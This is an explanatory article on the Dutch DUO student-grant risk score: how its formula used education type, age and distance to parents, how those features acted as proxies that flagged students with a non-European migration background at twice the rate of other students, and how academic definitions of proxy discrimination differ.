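# Proxy variables and ethnic disparity in government risk scores

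## The student grant checks and how the risk score was calculated

Agencies that pay out public benefits can rarely check every recipient. Many rank recipients by a risk score, a number meant to indicate how likely a person is to be breaking the rules, and check the people near the top. They compute the score from features, which are pieces of information about a person such as age or address. European law forbids unequal treatment on grounds such as ethnic origin, sex and religion, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Agencies normally leave these out of the calculation, but treatment can still be unequal because a feature may correlate with a protected characteristic. Such a feature is called a proxy. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024) gives the example of membership of a women's student society. An agency that singled out the members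 would be singling out women, even if it didn't use sex as a feature.

Discrimination is direct when someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic. It is indirect when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing *Profiled Without Protection* gives a Dutch example of direct discrimination. In 2013, the tax authorities introduced a childcare-benefit fraud detection model that used "non-Dutch nationality" as one of its criteria.

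The student grant checks are the best-documented Dutch example of indirect discrimination. From 2012 until June 2023, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gave every student who received the higher grant for living away from home a risk score from 0 to 180. The rule used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but not ethnicity, nationality or country of birth. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that more than 350,000 students received a score. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

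Nearly everything known about the rule comes from inquiries that began after DUO stopped using it. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), written for the education ministry, draws on about 3,500 documents and some fifty interviews. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, and reviewed its own procedures in *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). DUO pointed out that thirteen years had passed since the rule was designed and that some documents no longer existed.

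### The grant and the education tracks

The Dutch basic grant helps students in vocational, higher professional and university education with their living costs. It does not depend on the parents' income, though students from low-income families can get a supplement. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher amount, called the out-of-home grant. According to Amnesty International, vocational students in 2024 received €296.51 a month if they lived away from their parents and €90.85 if they lived with them. In higher education the amounts were €274.90 and €110.30. The difference is roughly €2,500 a year for a vocational student and €2,000 for a student in higher education. Before 2015 it could reach about €2,000 a year, according to PwC, and the state spent around €500 million on out-of-home grants in 2014. A student could collect the difference by registering at a relative's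 address while still living with their parents.

The score gave each type of education a weight. At about the age of twelve, Dutch children receive a recommendation for a secondary-school track based on their results and their teacher's assessment. The track largely determines their later education. The four-year track leads to MBO, vocational education with levels 1 to 4. The five-year track leads to HBO, higher professional education, and the six-year track to WO, university education. HBO and WO both count as higher education and award equivalent degrees, but the public tends to rank all the tracks, and incomes follow the same order. According to Amnesty International, people with an HBO or WO degree earned an average of €66,500 in 2023, compared with €48,200 for people with MBO 2, 3 or 4 and €39,300 for people with MBO 1 or less.

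In September 2015, while the score was in use, the government replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education. MBO students kept the grant, as did HBO and WO students who had started earlier, so the group that DUO checked shrank over a few years to mostly MBO students. The grant returned for higher education in September 2023, three months after DUO stopped using the score.

### From press reports to home visits

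The first warnings came in October 2007, when the Sociale Recherche Twente, a regional unit that investigates benefit fraud in the east of the country, told the government that it regularly found students wrongly receiving the out-of-home grant but had no power to act. DUO's predecessor could do little either, because it compared the student's address in the municipal population register with the parents' address, made no visits, and carried a heavy burden of proof. In the summer of 2009, a newspaper reported on the abuse and members of parliament questioned the education minister, who responded with an action plan that included risk profiles, more checks and a change in the law.

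The amended student finance act took effect on 10 December 2011 and changed three things, which PwC sets out.

- DUO no longer had to show that a student really lived with the parents. From January 2012 it was enough to show that the student did not live at the registered address.
- DUO could appoint inspectors to check addresses in person.
- DUO could impose fines on top of reclaiming the money. A first offence could cost up to 50 per cent of the excess grant, and a repeat offence up to 100 per cent and the end of all future student finance.

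The new definition of living at home mainly affected the consequences of a check. If an inspector found too little evidence that a student lived at the registered address, DUO could treat the student as living with their parents, wherever the student actually slept.

Contractors carried out the visits, at first municipal investigators and private firms, and in later years only private firms. DUO's 2022 instructions for inspectors, attached to its internal investigation, describe a visit step by step. Two inspectors come to the door, show a DUO identity card and make sure that the person who opens is an adult resident. They explain why they have come and ask for permission to enter. They must add that the resident may refuse, and that refusing has no direct consequences for the grant but DUO may then check in other ways. Inside, they look at the student's living space, take a statement from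 the student or another resident, and ask whether they may take photographs. They must warn a student that answering questions is not required. The resident reads, corrects and signs the statement. The inspectors then write a report with a recommendation, and DUO decides.

If nobody answers the door or the resident refuses to cooperate, the inspectors can try the parents' address or question the neighbours, from whom they should get at least two signed statements. The instructions also mention asking utility companies about water use, and warn that people understand the word "student" differently. The case of Mohammed, whom Amnesty International interviewed, gives some support to this warning. He lived with his uncle to help care for his grandmother and combined his studies with an internship and work as a taxi driver. Inspectors visited four times during the day and found nobody home. Three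 neighbours then stated that they had never seen "a student" at the address, and DUO revoked his grant and fined him.

A visit could also be badly timed. Maureen, another of the five former students whom Amnesty International interviewed, was training in hospitality management and lived with her grandmother in Rotterdam. She said the inspectors got in five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao, when most of her belongings were already in suitcases at her mother's house. DUO concluded that she did not live with her grandmother, and she had to repay €3,500. Both accounts come from people who contested DUO's decision, so they illustrate what could happen to students whose scores moved them up the list, but not how often such errors happened.

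DUO made about 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022. It initially aimed for 4,000 a year, which it estimated would cover a fifth of the students newly entering the risk group. After the grant ended for new students in higher education, visits fell to about 1,500 a year. Because DUO visited only a small share of recipients, it needed a way to choose which ones.

### How the designers chose the features and weights

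A project led by the education ministry developed the risk profile between 2009 and 2011, starting with a pilot in Twente. DUO's predecessor proposed criteria, investigators in Twente visited addresses that met them, and the two refined the criteria together. The first criteria were the distance between student and parents, the distance between student and school, a large number of people registered at one address, and moving house at certain times. Staff also searched lists of students by hand for patterns, such as two or more families whose children had registered at each other's addresses.

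In 2010 the pilot included Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and investigators from the province of North Holland. The participants held a workshop on risk profiling in March. The resulting rule kept only one of the four original criteria, the distance to the parents, and added age and type of education. PwC notes that these were the data DUO had available.

Staff who had worked on the design told Algorithm Audit in 2023 that they had chosen the criteria based on experience ("ervaring") and common sense ("gezond verstand"). Amnesty International's summary of DUO's internal investigation gives the reasoning for each criterion. DUO assumed that younger students and students in "lower" education live away from home less often, and that students registered close to their parents are more likely to be living with them.

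Two of these assumptions concern how many students in a group leave home, but DUO gave the score to students who had already said they had left. If few seventeen-year-olds move out, a seventeen-year-old who claims to have done so is more likely to be making a false claim only if false claims are at least as common at that age as at others. They may well be rarer, since a group in which few people move out may also contain few people who pretend to. A random sample of grant recipients can show whether they are, but experience and common sense cannot. DUO had such a sample from 2010, but nobody has found a record that it used the sample to justify the criteria.

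DUO derived the weights in 2010 from data on 934 students. No document records who these students were or how DUO picked them, which Algorithm Audit regards as a serious gap. If investigators had selected the 934 by hand because they already looked suspicious, any group the investigators were more inclined to suspect would be over-represented, receive a higher weight, and face more checks. Those checks would produce more cases from that group and seem to confirm the weight. The records that would show whether this happened are missing.

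No expert inside or outside the agency formally validated the profile. PwC found three informal substitutes: the designers had built the profile in a workshop with several agencies, the Twente investigators had visited about 80 addresses it selected, and the designers had asked themselves whether the rule seemed logical. PwC could not tell from the documents whether the designers believed that age, education and distance caused misuse or were only correlated with it.

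Algorithm Audit found no sign of intentional discrimination, and no sign that anyone had looked at which demographic groups ended up in the top categories, either during the design or in the years of use. The criteria appeared in letters to parliament and in court rulings from 2012, but the foundation found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them. Amnesty International, however, reports several credible signals of discrimination between 2010 and 2023, including concerns from DUO employees and lawyers, and says DUO did not investigate them properly. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a lawyer may complain that many clients in these cases have a migration background without knowing that distance or education type is the reason.

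### The formula

The rule itself is short enough to work out on paper:

score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 is a factor for the type of education. It is 1.2 for MBO levels 1 and 2, 1.1 for MBO levels 3 and 4, 1.0 for HBO and 0.8 for WO (university). A student in MBO level 1 or 2 therefore scores one and a half times as many points as a university student of the same age who lives equally far from their parents.

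R2 comes from a table that combines age with the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. DUO measured the distance in a straight line between postcodes. A Dutch postcode has four digits and two letters and covers a small area, often a single street. A distance of 0 km therefore means that student and parents share a postcode but not an address. These are the values of R2, as Holstege and colleagues reproduce them:

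| Distance to parents | Age 15-18 | 19-20 | 21-22 | 23-24 | 25-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 m to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| 1 to 2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2 to 5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5 to 10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10 to 20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20 to 50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 to 500 km | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
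| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distance affects the score most. An eighteen-year-old's score falls from 120 points at the shortest known distance to 20 at the longest, while moving from the youngest to the oldest age group lowers the score by 15 to 40 points. For most ages the steepest fall comes at 10 km, which is about the distance at which commuting from the parental home by bicycle stops being easy, though no surviving document gives that or any other reason for the limits.

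R3 is a correction for age and registration history, and it ranges from 0 to 30. It depends on three ages that Algorithm Audit lists: the student's age now, the age at which the student began living away from home, and the age at which the student moved to the present address. It adds points only for students of 21 or older who have had the same address for some years. For a student who is now 23 or 24 and left home at 17 or 18, R3 is 15 if the student has lived at the present address ever since, 10 if the student moved there at 19 or 20, and 0 if the student moved there at 21 or 22. For a student of 25 or older who has lived at the same address since the age of 17 or 18, R3 is 30. R3 restores part of what R2 deducts with age, so that a student who registered young at a suspicious distance does not move down the list merely by getting older.

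DUO then sorted the scores into six categories:

| Category | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high risk | 80 to 180 |
| 2 | High risk | 60 to 79 |
| 3 | Medium risk | 40 to 59 |
| 4 | Low risk | 20 to 39 |
| 5 | Very low risk | 1 to 19 |
| 6 | Unknown risk | 0 |

The upper limit of 180 is theoretical. It equals 1.2 × (120 + 30), the largest education factor times the sum of the largest R2 and the largest R3. No student can have both, because R2 is 120 only for students aged 18 or younger and R3 is 30 only for those aged 25 or older. The highest score possible from the tables is 144, for an MBO 1-2 student aged 18 or younger who shares a postcode with their parents.

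Category 6 was for students whose distance from their parents was unknown, and it scored 0. DUO did not know the distance if it lacked an address for either the student or the parents. That happened when the parents were dead or unknown, when a hardship clause applied, or when an address had not yet reached the system. In 2014, 34,050 of the 248,649 recipients, about one in seven, were in this category, and DUO gave them little priority.

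### One student, four scores

A 23-year-old student who lives 3 km from their parents and moved to their current address a year ago has an R2 of 55 and an R3 of 0. With the same housing situation, the student's score varies by type of education. In MBO 1-2 it is 1.2 × 55 = 66, which is high risk. In MBO 3-4 it is 60.5, which the published table rounds to 61, just high enough to be high risk. In HBO it is 55 and at university 44, both medium risk.

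If the student has lived at the same address since leaving home at 18, R3 is 15. The score then rises to 1.2 × 70 = 84 in MBO 1-2, which is very high risk, and to 56 at university, which is still medium. Because R1 multiplies the whole sum, the 15 points from R3 add 18 points to the score in MBO 1-2 and 12 at university.

The education factor mainly changed a student's risk category at distances of roughly 1 to 10 km and among students in their early twenties. At very short distances it hardly mattered, because nearly everyone was rated high risk anyway, and beyond 20 km nobody reached 60 points, the start of high risk, on R2 alone. R2 has 40 combinations of age and known distance. With R3 at 0, students in MBO 1-2 reach 60 points in 23 of them, compared with 22 for MBO 3-4, 20 for HBO and 15 for WO.

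DUO kept these weights after 2015, when the factors for HBO and WO had lost most of their use. It considered adjusting the profile but decided against it. From then on, the education factor mainly ranked MBO 1-2 students above MBO 3-4 students.

DUO split the list by region and sorted it from the highest risk score to the lowest. Caseworkers then picked students for home visits, a step called manual selection, so a high score did not by itself lead to a visit or a fine.

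### A fixed rule without data on origin

DUO calculated the risk score with a fixed rule. People wrote down the weights in 2010 and a computer looked them up, so the same student details gave the same score in 2013 and in 2022. News reports in 2023 spoke of a discriminating algorithm, but Algorithm Audit found that the system was not self-learning and did not use artificial intelligence. A machine-learning model sets its own weights by fitting them to past cases, and can change them each time it is trained. The tax authorities' childcare-benefits model had a self-learning element of this kind.

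In the published tables, education multiplies the other parts of the score, and age and distance share one table. PwC instead describes the score as three separate linear scores, one per feature, that DUO added together. If that were right, MBO 1-2 would add the same number of points for everyone. The points it added actually depended on age and distance: it added 48 points over WO for an eighteen-year-old in the parents' postcode and 2 points for a thirty-year-old who lived 100 km away.

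DUO recorded nationality to decide who was entitled to student finance but did not use it in the score. It held no data on migration background. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, assigns a migration background to anyone born outside the Netherlands or with at least one parent born abroad, whatever their citizenship. The audits of the score focus mainly on students with a non-European migration background, meaning those born outside Europe and those born in the Netherlands with at least one parent born outside Europe. This group includes students whose families come from the Caribbean part of the kingdom, who are usually Dutch citizens. A check on nationality would therefore have missed many students in this group.

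DUO saw no problem when it reviewed the profile after the childcare-benefits scandal because it asked whether the rule discriminated directly, and the rule contained no protected characteristic related to origin. Algorithm Audit found no indication that DUO asked about indirect discrimination at the time. To check for it, DUO would have needed to know how age, distance and education type relate to origin among its own students, and it had no such figures.

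### Timeline

- 2012: DUO begins to score all recipients of the out-of-home grant and to send inspectors to students it selects from the ranking.
- 2014: Government auditors draw a random sample of recipients to estimate how much misuse there is.
- 2015: The grant ends for new students in higher education, and DUO leaves the scoring rule as it is.
- 2018: DUO reviews the rule in response to the childcare-benefits scandal and sees no reason to change it.
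- 21 June 2023: DUO stops using the score, after journalists report that nearly all the students whom 32 lawyers had represented against the agency had a migration background.

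## How a score can sort people by a trait it never uses

A rule that does not use origin, like the one DUO used, can still rate one group as high risk more often than another if people in that group more often have the features that earn points. The size of the difference depends on the rule and on the make-up of each group, and a short formula combines the two.

### From the mix of features to the selection rate

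A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom a rule selects, for instance for a check. Write x for one combination of features, such as a 19-year-old in MBO 2 who lives 3 km from their parents, and g for a group. Then:

selection rate of g = sum over all x of P(selected | x) × P(x | g)

The factor P(selected | x) is the probability that the rule selects a person with combination x. For a fixed rule with a threshold, it is either 1 or 0. The factor P(x | g) is the share of group g that has the combination, so it depends on the population.

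If the rule does not use group membership, P(selected | x) is the same for everyone, and the difference between the selection rates of groups A and B is:

sum over all x of P(selected | x) × [P(x | A) − P(x | B)]

This is zero if the groups have the same mix of features, or if the differences in their features happen to cancel out. Otherwise the rule violates demographic parity, the condition that all groups have the same selection rate. Holstege and colleagues used this condition to measure bias in the student-grant score. The formula only describes selection by the rule. If a caseworker then picks from the list and can see a name, P(selected | x) may also differ between groups.

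### An invented population of 1,000 students

Suppose 200 students belong to group A and 800 to group B, with these features:

| Feature | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives near parents | 50% | 20% |
| In vocational education | 60% | 30% |
| Young | 40% | 60% |

Within each group the features are independent. Of the A students who live near their parents 60 per cent are in vocational education, and so are 60 per cent of those who live farther away. Four simple rules then give these results:

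| The rule flags students who are | Group A | Group B | Ratio of rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near parents | 100 (50%) | 160 (20%) | 2.5 | 30 |
| Near parents and vocational | 60 (30%) | 48 (6%) | 5 | 24 |
| Near parents, vocational and young | 24 (12%) | 29 (3.6%) | 3.3 | 8 |
| Near parents or vocational | 160 (80%) | 352 (44%) | 1.8 | 36 |

Because the features are independent within each group, the ratios multiply when a rule requires several features at once. Living near parents is 2.5 times as common in group A and vocational education is twice as common, so having both is 5 times as common. Being young is two-thirds as common in group A, so adding it lowers the ratio to about 3.3. A feature with this effect is called an inverse proxy.

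Adding education to the first rule doubles the ratio but shrinks the gap from 30 to 24 points, because the stricter rule flags far fewer people in both groups. The same change can therefore look like an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which figure is quoted. If the agency makes a fixed number of visits, the ratio is more informative because it gives the two groups' relative chance of a visit.

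The second rule can produce this disparity without reliably identifying each student's group. Of the 108 students it flags, 48 belong to group B, and it does not flag 140 of the 200 students in group A.

The percentages for single features do not determine the result unless the features are assumed to be independent. If 50 per cent of group A live near their parents and 60 per cent are in vocational education, the share with both features can be anything from 10 to 50 per cent. In group B it can be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. So the second rule could flag group A at half the rate of group B, or flag only members of group A. An auditor therefore needs counts for combinations of features. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) tested the three features of the student-grant score singly and in combination.

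### Why deleting a field does so little

An agency worried about discrimination may start by deleting the protected characteristic from its data. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that researchers call this blindness or treatment parity and mostly have a low opinion of it. The formula shows why, since deletion makes P(selected | x) equal for both groups but does not change P(x | g). The four rules in the table never used group membership, so deleting it would leave every disparity unchanged.

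Deleting a proxy can reduce the disparity or increase it. If the agency drops education from the second rule, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, and if it drops distance instead, to 2. With the fourth rule, which flags students who have either feature, dropping education raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.5, and dropping distance raises it to 2. Removing youth from the third rule raises the ratio from 3.3 to 5, even though youth also correlates with group membership.

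Machine learning creates a further problem because the model can compensate for a missing field when it is retrained. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) used a public dataset of about 48,000 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and treated a positive prediction as approval for a loan. They removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question in the tree was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

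If the obvious stand-ins are removed as well, a model may rely on less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model without access to genetic test results or family history could infer the same information from television viewing, spending or location data. They quote Barocas and Selbst's observation in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a model with many variables will determine how relevant group membership is "whether or not that information is an input". The student-grant score could not compensate for a removed variable in this way because its weights were fixed.

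Even in a fixed formula, a deleted proxy can keep its influence through other features. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) show this for a linear score in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Let P be the proxy and X another feature that P partly causes, so that X = βP + other causes. The score is R = λ_P × P + λ_X × X. Each unit of P then adds λ_P directly and λ_X × β through X. If β is 2 and λ_X is 3, each unit of P still adds 6 points after the designer deletes P from the formula. To remove the effect, the designer has to keep P in the formula and give it a weight of −6.

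The designer therefore needs data on the proxy to neutralise it. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the same difficulty with the protected characteristic itself: the law against unequal treatment forbids considering it, but avoiding unequal effects requires considering it. Cofone proposes altering the training data before a model uses them, since blocking a field rarely protects the group.

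### Stand-ins and features that predict by themselves

So far the example has left out whether the features have anything to do with misuse. Suppose the agency has a record for each of the 1,000 students, and that the records show misuse by 10 per cent of those who live near their parents and 6.8 per cent of the others. Distance predicts misuse, so using it seems reasonable. At least two quite different situations could produce these figures:

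| Students with recorded misuse | Near parents | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| All students, in either situation | 26 of 260 (10%) | 50 of 740 (6.8%) |
| Distance only stands in for group: A | 18 of 100 (18%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Distance only stands in for group: B | 8 of 160 (5%) | 32 of 640 (5%) |
| Distance predicts by itself: A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Distance predicts by itself: B | 16 of 160 (10%) | 43 of 640 (6.7%) |

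In the stand-in situation, distance does not predict misuse within either group. It predicts misuse overall only because more of the nearby students belong to group A, which has a higher recorded rate. That higher rate might be real, or earlier investigators might have checked group A more often. In the other situation, distance predicts misuse about equally well in both groups, and group A has more students who live nearby. An agency that doesn't know who belongs to which group sees only the top row and cannot tell the situations apart. Selection rates don't distinguish them either, because a rule based on distance flags 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B in both.

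A feature can be a proxy for one characteristic but not another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it is a sign of a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop helping to predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. The original model would still charge Black customers more on average, but as a side effect of pricing genetic risk.

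Many proxies predict an outcome for several reasons at once. Prince and Schwarcz discuss a life insurer that is not allowed to use sex but whose model infers it from names or social media activity. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of differences an insurer could measure, such as smoking, and perhaps partly because of social roles that are hard to measure. The inferred sex would capture some of each of these effects.

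### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Researchers disagree about which of these situations counts as proxy discrimination. The broadest definitions are based on correlation. Barocas and Selbst wrote that criteria "genuinely relevant in making rational and well-informed decisions" can also be reliable proxies for group membership. Their account covers both situations in the table, which is why Prince and Schwarcz criticise it. Algorithm Audit's approach to the student-grant score is similar and requires only a strong correlation.

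In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) says there is no obvious threshold for how strong the correlation must be, and no obvious point at which a feature becomes relevant enough to justify using it despite the correlation. Tschantz adds that the correlation depends on the population, and may be strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. For the student-grant score, the relevant population is the recipients of the out-of-home grant, whose make-up changed after the 2015 reform.

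Defining a proxy by correlation also includes features that hardly anyone would object to. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, used to predict who will get sickle-cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but calling the test a proxy for race would be odd because it measures the cause of the disease.

#### Use inside the rule

Datta and colleagues count a computation inside a program as a proxy if it is strongly associated with the protected group and changing its value can change the program's output. The association must hold in both directions, so that the computed value predicts the group and the group predicts the computed value. They point out that a model's inputs, if there are enough of them, will together predict almost any protected characteristic, so a definition that required prediction in only that direction would rule out most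 machine-learned models.

Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect proxy, dividing the information that two variables share by the total information in both. For the invented rule that flags vocational students who live near their parents, the measure is about 0.05, although the rule flags group A at five times the rate of group B. They found a similarly low value, 0.044, for the rule that decided promotions among 118 firefighters in New Haven, which was the subject of a US Supreme Court case on race. An auditor who set the threshold at 0.2, for example, would clear both rules.

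The definition can detect proxies that don't show up in selection rates. In one example, a bank uses postcodes to lend to white applicants. It then also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in one and will probably decline, so that approval no longer correlates with race. Demographic parity would hold, but the program still contains a step that separates applicants by race and affects the decision.

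Finding such a step requires the program's code. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions they consider natural. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, and they concede that someone could evade it by rewriting the program. The definition can also miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. They leave it to a person to decide whether a proxy is acceptable. When they removed sex from a Japanese credit dataset, the resulting model relied on joblessness, which correlated with sex but which a bank might be able to justify using.

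#### Causal definitions

Kilbertus and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. A proxy is any variable that the protected characteristic influences, directly or through others, and that we decide should not affect the outcome. They write do(P = p) for setting the proxy to the value p by intervention, as an experimenter would, instead of looking at people who happen to have that value. A score R is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′:

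P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Some researchers work with proxies because it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean, whereas changing the name on an application is easy to imagine.

In their framework, the opposite of a proxy is a resolving variable, one that the characteristic influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and when adjusted for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If we accept choice of department as a legitimate reason for the overall gap, it is a resolving variable, and the gap is not evidence of discrimination.

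Data alone cannot show which account is right, even when they include everyone's group. Kilbertus and colleagues constructed two sets of equations that generate the same data on group, features, outcome and best prediction. In one set, the group influences the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also does so by another route. No statistic calculated from the data can distinguish the two. The auditor therefore has to know the causal graph, which is a condition of the method according to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020).

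Tschantz raises a different objection, that a useful proxy need not be an effect of the trait. An employer who wants to avoid staff with high medical costs could favour applicants who are willing to collect shopping carts. That willingness and low medical costs both result from good health, and neither causes the other.

The test is easy to apply to a rule as simple as the student-grant score, because setting the distance to another value plainly changes the score. The rule therefore fails if distance is a proxy, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is one. A critic could argue that it is, because family circumstances linked to origin affect how far students move. A defender could call distance a resolving variable, because it bears on whether a student has really left home.

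#### Why the feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by two conditions. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and the practice must be useful to whoever applies it at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. Banks and insurers that refused to serve black neighbourhoods to avoid black customers met both conditions intentionally. A company can also meet them unintentionally if it uses whatever predicts its losses and the prediction works through group membership.

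They distinguish three ways in which this can happen, according to why the protected characteristic itself predicts the outcome:

- In causal cases it produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does.
- In opaque cases it stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women drive more carefully.
- In indirect cases it stands in for something measurable that is missing from the data, as when an employer who needs tall staff has no data on height and a model uses signs of an applicant's sex instead.

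Better data can help with the last two. For example, an insurer with sensors that record sudden braking has less need to use a driver's sex, or proxies for it, to predict risk. But more data would not stop a model from using a variable that causes the outcome.

One can test for this by adding the protected characteristic to a statistical model of the outcome and seeing whether the feature loses its predictive power, as distance does in the stand-in situation. Prince and Schwarcz cite a study of one car insurer, co-authored by Schwarcz, that used such reasoning to conclude that credit-based scores did not operate as a proxy for income. Tschantz shows how the test can mislead. If two features are equally good predictors, ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives each a weight of 0.5, though either one alone would get 1. An auditor who starts with the first feature and adds the second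 sees the first feature's weight halve and concludes that the first is a proxy for the second. Starting with the second leads to the opposite conclusion.

Oddly, the definition can also exempt a rule written by hand because the rule is badly designed. A feature that does not predict misuse is not useful, so using it is not proxy discrimination unless the designers intended to target the group, however unequal the selection rates are. It would still have what American lawyers call a disparate impact, roughly the counterpart of indirect discrimination.

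Tschantz compared these definitions in a single framework and concluded that none is clearly correct. A precise definition would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. In this view, *proxy discrimination* is a name for several related concerns, which grow more serious as more of them apply. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an article on American law, suggests that lawmakers could instead gradually develop caps on a variable's proxy power. They would first have to choose a measure, because the invented rule with a ratio of 5 would look extreme under a cap on ratios but harmless under a cap on the 0-to-1 scale.

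### What an auditor of the student-grant score would need to know

| Definition | Condition | Facts and judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst | A criterion, even a relevant one, also sorts people by group | Features by origin among grant recipients; evidence on whether the criterion is relevant to misuse |
| Datta and colleagues | A step in the rule is associated with the group and affects the result | The full rule; features by origin; thresholds for both conditions; a judgement on whether the use is acceptable |
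| Kilbertus and colleagues | Setting a proxy to another value changes the scores | A defensible causal graph from origin to the features; a decision on which features are proxies and which are resolving |
| Prince and Schwarcz | A feature is useful because it stands in for the group | Misuse by feature and by origin, from students whom nobody picked on suspicion; for intent, the designers' reasons |

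The full rule is public, and surviving accounts of the design give some of the designers' reasons. Random samples of recipients can provide data on misuse if they include enough students from each group. The causal graph and the choice of resolving variables are open to debate. Statistics Netherlands supplied counts of the features by origin in May 2024, eleven months after DUO had stopped using the score.

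## What population statistics showed about the score

The first figures on origin came from lawyers. According to Algorithm Audit, they told journalists in 2023 that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. But these were students whom DUO had already accused and who had found a lawyer, so the figure could not show what the score had contributed. PwC examined the selection itself but had no data on students' origin, so it used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, as the education minister explained in an answer printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), the lower house's record of written questions. This method gives students from the same neighbourhood the same value whatever their origin, which tends to blur differences between groups.

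In May 2024, Algorithm Audit published an analysis based on the origin of the students themselves. The minister wrote that it suggested a stronger distortion than PwC's work had.

### How Statistics Netherlands counted the students

DUO sent Statistics Netherlands records on eight sets of students. According to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the web page for its code and data, the records contained each student's citizen service number, education, age, distance to parents and risk category, along with the outcome of any check or appeal. The statistics office linked them to its own data on where the students and their parents were born. It returned only tables, such as the number of 19- and 20-year-old university students in each origin group, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned the origin of any individual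 student. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, mentions this route for organisations that may not process such data themselves.

One of the eight sets includes all 248,650 students who received the out-of-home grant on 1 February 2014, and another includes all 50,230 who received it on 1 February 2019. For both dates, the office counted students by origin in 341 groups, including all 180 combinations of education type, age band and distance band. The other six sets are two random samples and four years of students who had lodged objections.

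Algorithm Audit did not test the 2014 and 2019 differences for statistical significance. Such a test is used to judge whether a difference in a sample could be due to chance in who was sampled, but the tables cover every recipient on those two days. If the tables put the share with a non-European migration background at 22.0 per cent, that is one count divided by another and has no margin of error.

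The counts can still be wrong for other reasons. Algorithm Audit warned that it could not guarantee that DUO's database queries were complete and free of errors. Holstege and colleagues note that Statistics Netherlands also rounded every count to the nearest ten and did not publish results for groups smaller than ten. Rounding barely affects the percentages for a category of 42,800 students, but a published 10 out of 20 could stand for anything from 10 out of 24 (42 per cent) to 14 out of 15 (93 per cent). Percentages for rare combinations of features therefore need caution.

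### Where the ratio of 2.0 comes from

Of the recipients in 2014, 9.5 per cent were born outside Europe and 12.5 per cent were born in the Netherlands to at least one parent from outside Europe. Together, these two groups made up the 22.0 per cent with a non-European migration background, about 54,700 students. Another 6.3 per cent had a European migration background, and 71.7 per cent were of Dutch origin. The figures exclude foreigners who come to the Netherlands to study, because they do not receive the grant.

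The score rated 42,800 students as high or very high risk, and 36.0 per cent of them had a non-European migration background. The selection rates, here the shares of each group that the score rated high or very high, follow from these numbers:

- With a non-European migration background: 36.0 per cent of 42,800 is about 15,400 students, which is 28 per cent of 54,700.
- Everyone else: the remaining 27,400 students are 14 per cent of 193,900.

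The ratio is 2.0. Algorithm Audit reports the same figure, although it compares the group only with students of Dutch origin. The results are nearly the same because 92 per cent of "everyone else" was of Dutch origin.

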